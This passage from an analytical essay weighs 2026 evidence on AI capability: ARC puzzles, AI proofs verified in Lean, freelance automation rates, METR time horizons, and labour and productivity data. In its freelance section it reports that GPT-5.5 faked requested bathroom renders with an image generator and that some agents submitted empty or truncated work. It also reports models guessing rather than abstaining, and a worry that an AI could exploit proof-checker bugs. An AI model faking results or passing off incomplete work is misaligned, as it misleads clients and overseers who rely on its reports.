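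The sceptics' best experimental argument is still that current systems are weak at lasting learning. Notes and long contexts provide only part of it, and methods that change the weights are at an early stage. It is unclear how much lasting learning transformative AI needs. A system that designs drugs could start every project from the same fixed weights if its notes were good and its developers updated it every few months.

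### From one model to a whole paradigm

A failed experiment shows that a particular model, with a given prompt and set of tools, could not do a task. Apple's experiments were sound evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not reliably write out hundreds of moves by itself. To extend this to deep learning in general, a researcher would have to show that the failure persists as models grow and after training aimed at fixing it, and that it does not depend on a quirk of the test, such as a row of identical symbols.

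In work first released in 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of different sizes questions such as who had won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. Larger models knew more of the separate facts, but when they knew both facts, they failed to combine them about as often as smaller models did. This trend seemed to show that scale did not help models combine facts. The models failed less often when they first wrote down the intermediate question and answered it, a technique that is now an ordinary part of current deep learning.

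Successes have the same limits. The million error-free moves came from a system in which people had defined every step, so they do not show that a model could organise a long project. Puzzle tests also provide little evidence about fields where nobody can check the answer. The most informative experiments test one ability across several generations of models, with and without tools, but researchers have done few of these for continual learning.

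## Performance on new problems, from puzzle tests to research mathematics

Researchers can test a large model on problems that were not in its training data in two ways, by writing new problems and keeping them secret or by using problems that nobody has solved. In 2026 models did very well on both, and much of the sceptical case now depends on how one explains these results.

### The ARC puzzles

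In 2019 François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill by using enough training data. A program that has played a hundred million games of chess may beat someone who has played a thousand, but the person learned far more from each game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills: how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it needed. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, similarly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

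Chollet's original test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. In one puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair has green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. The second grid is the same except that the cells inside the loops are yellow. The solver then gets a new grid of green lines and has to produce its partner, correct in every cell. The solver has to infer the rule, which differs from puzzle to puzzle. Most people find these puzzles easy, but GPT-4o solved only about 5 per cent of them in 2024. That December, a preview of o3 solved 76 per cent at an estimated $20 a puzzle, and 88 per cent with 172 times as much computation.

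ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules, and reasoning models at first scored below 10 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition, which limits computation, scored 24 per cent at $0.20 a task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25 per cent. Outside the competition, ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

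ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small games. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. A player might press an arrow, see a block move, find that grey cells stop it, and eventually discover that the level ends when the block covers a matching shape. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A system scores 100 per cent only if it finishes every level in no more actions than they did.

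People can solve all of the games. The best frontier model scored 0.51 per cent at launch, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78 per cent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one setup and 99.9 per cent with another, and on 96 per cent of levels it used fewer actions than the median person tested. This is roughly the efficiency Chollet had in mind, though this measure counts only actions in the game, not the trillions of tokens the model had processed beforehand.

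Astra's two runs were also expensive, at about $26,000 and $19,000. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost against score because the foundation treats efficiency as part of intelligence. Repeating the 62.7 per cent run at medium reasoning effort raised the cost to $48,000, because the model made many more moves, and lowered the score to 38.6 per cent.

### Whether the harness or the model deserves the credit

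In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize and Faisal give these scores on version 3:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
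| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The adapter used with Astra contains no information about the games, although Constantin (2026) credits it rather than the model in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. It spares the model from rebuilding its train of thought at every move, which human players don't have to do either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, yet on one of the games neither it nor any other frontier model got past the first level. With its reasoning preserved, it finished all six levels. The model itself also matters, since OpenAI's best score without the adapter rose eightfold between July and September.

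A better objection is that developers have learned to train for this kind of test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* makes this objection about version 2. The company Poetiq raised scores on that version with software that had a model write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors. Poetiq conceded that this solver was specialised but said that the system that produced it was general. Keeping the puzzles secret stops a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on those. The purest test of novelty is therefore a model's first attempt at a new format, which the models of the day have failed each time.

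Models have taken less time to succeed on each new version, though. Version 1 took about five years, version 2 at most fifteen months (Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2 per cent in June 2026) and version 3 less than six months. Success on version 3 may not have required retraining. Zeng and colleagues kept the models' weights fixed and changed only the harness, which made the model write a program for how each game works, test it against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent. This somewhat overstates the harness's effect, because games that scored below 80 got a second run and the higher score counted. People also supplied the method. Even so, the models evidently had most of the necessary ability before anyone found a way to use it.

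*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, using a compressed open model on one graphics card for nine hours with no internet connection. The agents saved reusable scripts, confirmed rules and discarded hypotheses to files. They were not trained on the test games, so everything they learned about a game was in the files and the context. This is impressive adaptation within a task, but it makes no progress on the problem of lasting learning.

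### Mistakes on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026) tests models on 544 questions that are easy for people. Kelly and colleagues at Google built them from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

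Repetition made a difference, so at least some of the models' errors vary from one attempt to the next. If errors were purely random, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get five tries in a row right only 86 per cent of the time. This inconsistency is a problem for anyone who wants a model to process a thousand similar invoices.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. LeCun could fairly cite this to support the view that models learn little from text about how the world looks. But a set of questions developed from known failures will overstate how often models fail at easy things in general. Kelly and colleagues use it to make the more modest argument that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model can perform but don't show how badly it can fail.

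Models also differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by taking the factual questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculating the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, which it calls the hallucination rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

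These rates are shares of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. If two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59 per cent gives about 24 false answers to the other 40, and the one with a rate of 4 per cent gives one or two. All four models come from the same paradigm, so frequent guessing can't be an unavoidable result of it. But the model that guessed most often also scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so better problem-solving evidently does not make a model better at identifying the limits of its knowledge.

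### Problems nobody had solved

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, contains unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, with answers a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains problems on the scale of a small research project. The best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. OpenAI helped fund FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, which casts slight doubt on the result.

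Unsolved problems leave much less room for memorization, because no answer exists to leak into the training data. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the start of the run of AI results to May 2026, when an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, during a dispute over credit with two mathematicians who were working on a rival proof.

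On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. People had chosen and stated the problems, and posing an open problem well takes considerable thought, but in most cases they gave the model no further guidance.

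OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) reports that about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes downloading all of that code and running the checks independently. By 20 November, no AI result with a Lean certificate had been retracted, while several without one had, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

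On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, written by their models, that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic relative of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Written out in full, both have n! terms for an n-by-n table, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ when n is 20. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant in roughly n³ steps. The new proofs establish that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n. Both proofs come in Lean versions, as Aaronson (November 2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result,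 for the time being, the most important complexity result of the year.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is in Aaronson's plain version about how closely the primes follow a simple random pattern. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to n never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is a million. Mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, but many expected a proof to take decades.

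Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. Zvi quotes at length from Alpöge's letter about how the proof came about. The letter's timeline covers 41 days, from an OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge had noticed two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and looked for the corresponding situation in the real problem.

The approach derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov invented for a version of the hypothesis in a simpler number system. To show that a set of N points is small, Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so N ≤ D. If the polynomial vanishes m times at each point, then N ≤ D/m, and a large m makes the bound much sharper. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing. Claude proposed imitating it with a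 chain of theta lifts, a known device for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links. Alpöge presents this as the suggestion that would astonish mathematicians, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

No paper accompanied the announcement. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge did not publish the written-out version, which is more than 250,000 pages long.

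The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), issued a day later, gives four reasons for full confidence in the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the community's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, some written by third parties in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

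That last step addresses Aaronson's worry that an AI could exploit a bug in Lean, since past bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. The AI would have to get a false proof past all of the checkers at once. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that the main theorems rest on only three basic axioms, with none of the placeholders that Lean programmers use for missing steps, and that Claude wrote one of the checkers, con-leche. That would be a problem if con-leche were the only checker, but Lean's official kernel agrees with it, and con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

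The checks show that the theorem is true but not why. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians value proofs as reasons that people can share and understand, and that a formal object nobody understands doesn't fill that role. This is a persuasive account of what mathematicians want, but it has little bearing on capability, since the system found a correct argument that no training text contained, whether or not people can follow it yet.

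### Marcus's objections

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done it alone and that Alpöge's instincts shaped the work throughout.

Alpöge's own letter supports much of this, at least for the early stages. Neuroskeptic (2026) points out in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that nobody outside Anthropic can measure the division of labour, because the company has not released the full logs. A direct test would give the same model the bare statement and the same computation, without Alpöge. But human guidance fails as an objection to AI mathematics in general, because most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts, and Neuroskeptic mentions a further batch of serious proofs in late November that AI agents produced with no human input.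 Needing a guide counts against calling the system AGI, but a system that needed one gifted scientist to guide it could still change the pace of science.

Marcus also stresses the dependence on Lean, which he calls a special-purpose symbolic system. The Riemann proof probably depended on it completely. Lean let the model build on small results that had already passed its checks, and it is hard to see how anyone could otherwise keep 17 million lines consistent. Lean looks less essential for shorter arguments. FrontierMath answers need no formal proof, and more than half of the October manuscripts came without Lean code, although OpenAI may have used formal checking in training or in work it did not publish. All the known retractions, however, are of uncertified results.

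Marcus doubts that other fields will have anything like Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more wrote over many years. Mathlib was indispensable to Alpöge's code, which depends directly on nothing else. Yet the new code is about eight times as long as Mathlib, which Marcus puts at over two million lines, and Williams suspects that it exceeds all the Lean code people have ever written. A model that can write that much doesn't have to wait for volunteers to build a library. But this helps only where the contents can be worked out by reasoning. Computation can't supply data on how patients respond to a drug, for example, because somebody has to treat the patients.

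Marcus compares the proof with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little else. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that also writes software and plays the ARC games, where no proof checker or formal library is available. It is stronger as a warning that skill at one task doesn't guarantee skill at another. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, proved an old conjecture but got stuck in a puzzle game that people can solve. Williams accepts that models may go on to solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

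Marcus also complains that the proof is inelegant and had produced no new techniques. That was reasonable on 22 November, but the criticism may not last. Neuroskeptic reports that experts find the argument brilliantly creative, and Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares it to Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which Go professionals first took for a mistake and later admired.

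### How far a test can reach

Marcus's remaining claim is that the method won't work outside verifiable domains. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that limit but considers AI research verifiable, one of the things one can "definitely test". A developer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss. Williams finds it plausible that AI research resembles work in verifiable domains, because both involve mathematical optimisation, but thinks nobody knows yet.

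The argument depends heavily on the word "definitely". Suppose a model generates 10,000 ideas, of which one is good, and a test wrongly passes 1 per cent of the bad ones. About 100 bad ideas pass along with the good one, so a passing idea has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Lean passes practically no bad ideas, so a model can search blindly with it for as long as the money lasts. Repeated testing can make up for a noisy test. A second independent test leaves about one bad idea, and a third almost certainly leaves only the good one. This fails if each test is expensive, or if the errors are not independent, as when a flawed idea appeals to every judge for the same reason.

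| Work | Test | Cost of one test | How a bad idea can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Usually seconds or minutes | A bug shared by all the checkers |
| Software | Running a set of tests | Usually seconds or minutes | The tests miss a case |
| AI training methods | Training a model and measuring it | Hours to months | Chance, or a gain that vanishes at larger scale |
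| Drugs | Trials on patients | Years | Chance, or a poor measure of health |
| Strategy or history | Expert judgement | Varies | The experts share a mistake |

AI research is somewhere in the middle. The measurements are objective, and small experiments take little compute. But what matters is how a method performs in a very large model, where it can behave differently. Yudkowsky is right that AI research is testable, and the Riemann proof gives some reason to expect progress in it. But that doesn't mean progress will be as fast as in mathematics, where discarding a wrong idea takes almost no effort.

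The natural sciences divide in a similar way. Neuroskeptic expects physics to benefit quickly, because much of the work is getting the mathematics right. Progress in biology and neuroscience depends on data, which are never certain, and is almost never held up by a missing proof. This supports Marcus's view, though the limit is then laboratory time and money, and automated laboratories could loosen it. Marcus's list of verifiable domains is probably too short, and Yudkowsky's formula is little help with work for which nobody can devise a good test.

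### Whether a network with a proof checker is still the current paradigm

The Riemann proof falls well within the full set of methods that companies were scaling in 2026. It falls outside the current paradigm if that means a neural network on its own, but that definition also excludes every coding agent that runs its programs. As with Claude Code, Marcus can claim the combination as neurosymbolic, but the label is no reason to expect it to stall.

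The network produced the long chain of theta lifts. Lean, which dates from 2013 and is not trained on data, rejects bad steps and can fill in some routine ones, but in over a decade it had made no progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Few people would credit a laboratory discovery to the instrument that confirmed it, even if the discovery would have been impossible without it.

The ARC games are a purer case because nobody supplied a formal language for them. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. Marcus has argued for decades that intelligence needs explicit symbols and rules, and Astra's behaviour supports that. He also expected that engineers would have to build them in, but Astra developed its own in these games.

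## AI in paid work, the economy and AI research

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a perfect score on the ARC games is only indirect evidence of it. Clients, employers and AI companies can provide more direct evidence. AI agents have improved very quickly at paid projects, but their measured effects on employment and output are still small. Their effect on AI research matters most to the dispute, because a system that can do research might find the new idea that sceptics think is missing.

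### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often an agent can complete a freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio work and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most of them judge the agent's work at least as good.

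The best agent managed 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Judges found 46 per cent of the agents' submissions to be of poor quality and 36 per cent to be incomplete. Some agents submitted empty files, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Later results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

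| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

The harness improved along with the models. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. The rise therefore overstates how much the networks themselves improved, although clients have no reason to care about the distinction.

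Fable 5.2 still fails 59 per cent of the projects. Anthropic does not break these failures down by type, but earlier failures give some idea of what is hard. Fable 5's model of an engagement ring looked good at first glance, but its prongs were crude. Asked to design a bathroom in 3D and make realistic pictures of it, GPT-5.5 built a rough, malformed model and faked the pictures with an image generator. Models also failed at transcribing music and playtesting real-time games, tasks a skilled person can do quickly. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check their own visual and interactive work. This fits the finding of *Humanity's First Exam* that most of the models' mistakes on easy questions are visual.

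Even a perfect score would leave a lot of remote work untested. The index excludes projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results, because such projects are hard to turn into a standard test.

An automation rate of 41 per cent also saves clients less than 41 per cent of their costs, because they must pay for the agent's attempts and for checking the results. Suppose a client lets an agent try a $200 project first and hires a professional if it fails. The professional's expected fee is 0.59 × $200, or $118, so the client saves money only if the attempt and the checking together cost less than about $82. The Center for AI Safety budgeted up to $150 per project for Fable 5. Checking is also hard to automate. An AI judge that matched human judges on older models passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.3 per cent.

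### METR's time horizon

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It estimates how long skilled people take over a set of software and research tasks, mostly by having them do the tasks, and then gives the same tasks to models. A curve relates the two:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

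| Model | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 (2024) | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a work week |

The last figure comes from a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Over the full period since 2019, it doubled about every six and a half months, according to METR (2026).

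Success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Putting both figures into the formula gives β = 0.58, which implies 95 per cent success on tasks of about two minutes. The 80 per cent horizon appears to be growing at much the same rate as the 50 per cent horizon, though, so reliability is improving too.

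The individual estimates are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because the tests contained too few tasks it could not do. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much better established than any single estimate.

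Some doublings of the time horizon represent more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons kept growing at the same pace over the harder range, which counts in the models' favour.

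The biggest limitation of time horizons is the choice of tasks. On the RLI, a model's success rate does not fall as projects get longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided it could not use time horizons there. Most of METR's original tasks had a clear measure of success, and its update added more that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of these required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A "work week" describes what GPT-6 Astra can do in software well, but it is a poor guide to what the model could do in an architect's office.

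### Programmers with and without AI

A model can do well on tests without making anyone more productive. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI speeds up programmers, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

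METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original programmers took part again, and AI now cut their time by 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. For 47 new recruits, the reduction was 4 per cent, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

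The trial probably underestimated the benefit. Many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12 per cent speed-up on the tasks where programmers had expected AI to help most, twice the average over all tasks.

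Sceptics often cite the 2025 trial, but it tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and even the follow-up predates models with time horizons of a day or more. The trial is still a reason to be careful with surveys in which workers say how much AI helps them, because the programmers' own estimates were wrong by almost 40 percentage points.

### Employment

Freelance markets should show effects early, since a client who no longer needs a writer can stop posting jobs. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7 per cent in the categories most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, ratings and experience also became worse predictors of who got hired, and price became a better one. The data end when the best agents were completing about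 4 per cent of RLI projects, so they are weak evidence of the effects that agents ten times as successful will have.

Newer counts show larger declines, but their causes are harder to identify. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, while the whole market fell by 19.1 per cent. At most about ten points of the decline are therefore specific to beginners, and something other than AI may have caused much of the rest.

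*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) examined 34.8 million US job postings from larger employers. Companies whose share prices moved more closely with the use of AI agents later posted fewer jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure predicted 2.1 per cent lower growth in postings over six months, and 4.7 per cent lower growth after Anthropic released a much more capable version of Claude Code. The decline was concentrated in junior jobs. Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, and companies may hire less for reasons that also move their shares. The study found no such effect for AI use in general once it accounted for agents, which suggests that the effect depends on what the systems can do.

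Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found in US payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found nothing comparable in Danish records. Across 11 exposed occupations, they ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1 per cent, although many workers used chatbots and reported saving time.

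Call centres ought to be among the easiest workplaces to automate. An early experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant let support staff resolve about 14 per cent more problems an hour. At that rate, a company could handle the same number of calls with about 12 per cent fewer staff. If better support led customers to ask for 14 per cent more of it, the company would need as many staff as before.

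### Productivity

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known sceptical estimate of AI's effect on the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He assumed that AI could affect about 20 per cent of US work, measured by value, and that companies could profitably automate 23 per cent of that within ten years. Each of those tasks would then cost about 14.4 per cent less. Multiplying the three gives the gain in total factor productivity, which is output for given amounts of labour and capital:

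0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

That is about two thirds of one per cent over a decade. Goldman Sachs had suggested in 2023 that AI could raise labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

Two of Acemoglu's three inputs now look too low. He took the savings from two early experiments (one was the call-centre study) in which AI assisted people with single tasks. Agents that finish whole projects save far more when they succeed. If companies could automate 80 per cent of the exposed work and save 40 per cent of its cost, the same formula would give 6.4 per cent, which is ten times his estimate but still far short of an industrial revolution. Reaching transformative AI with this approach requires assuming that AI can do most work, including physical work, or that it speeds up the invention of new technology, which Acemoglu left out.

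Productivity statistics can't yet test Acemoglu's estimate, because it amounts to less than 0.07 per cent a year and US productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from one year to the next. Growth in 2024 was above the 2010s average, but that was before agents could complete whole projects. Within a few years, the statistics could rule out an effect as large as Goldman Sachs's estimate, but they could not distinguish an effect the size of Acemoglu's from zero.

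Weak effects on the whole economy can come from slow adoption as well as from weak technology. Suppose AI could do half of all work at half the cost, but companies used it for only 4 per cent of that half. Costs would fall by 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. They would also fall by 1 per cent if AI could do only 2 per cent of all work at half the cost, and every company already used it for that. National statistics would look the same in both cases. Companies were slow to adopt earlier technologies too, so both sides should expect small effects after three or four years.

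Data from inside companies could show whether adoption or capability is the bottleneck. If it is adoption, companies that have reorganised their work around AI should be far ahead of similar companies that have not, and their gains should keep growing even while they use the same model. If it is capability, gains at the most eager adopters should level off soon after each new model and rise again when a better one arrives. Tsyvinski's result for the new Claude Code is a small piece of evidence for a capability limit that newer models are easing. Companies would also need to record which tasks they gave to AI and then took back, because those tasks are the clearest sign of what it cannot do.

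### Driving and robots

LeCun's case against language models relies heavily on examples from the physical world. He points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while car companies have recorded millions of hours of driving and still cannot sell a car that can drive itself everywhere.

Robotaxis have weakened the second half of that comparison. By April 2025 Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo was providing 250,000 paid rides a week in driverless cars. Waymo's Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human driving in the same cities and found roughly 80 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries. But the cars depend on detailed maps, expensive sensors and staff who can advise them remotely, and they operate only in areas that Waymo has prepared. LeCun's point about sample efficiency still stands, because Waymo has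 shown that deep learning can support safe driving with extensive engineering support, not that a machine can learn to drive from 20 hours of practice.

AI is less advanced at physical work. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, after training in about 100 others, though it still made many mistakes. General models are also getting better at manipulating simulated objects. On the RoboDojo Sim test, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, compared with 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 29.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. This is some evidence against the claim that models trained largely on text can't acquire physical skills. But simulation leaves out worn gears, slippery objects and the consequences of breaking something, so the result is little help in predicting when a robot could do a plumber's job.

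AI that could not do physical work could still be transformative by speeding up science, although laboratory work would limit how fast science could advance. AI research is an exception, because almost all of its experiments run on computers.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, measured as the share of lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have estimated the share at 90 per cent or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

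Anthropic acknowledges that the amount of code written is a poor measure of progress, since people can write a lot of it without achieving much. In March, the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that AI roughly quadrupled their output. The true figure may well be lower, given how much the programmers in METR's study overestimated AI's effect on their own productivity.

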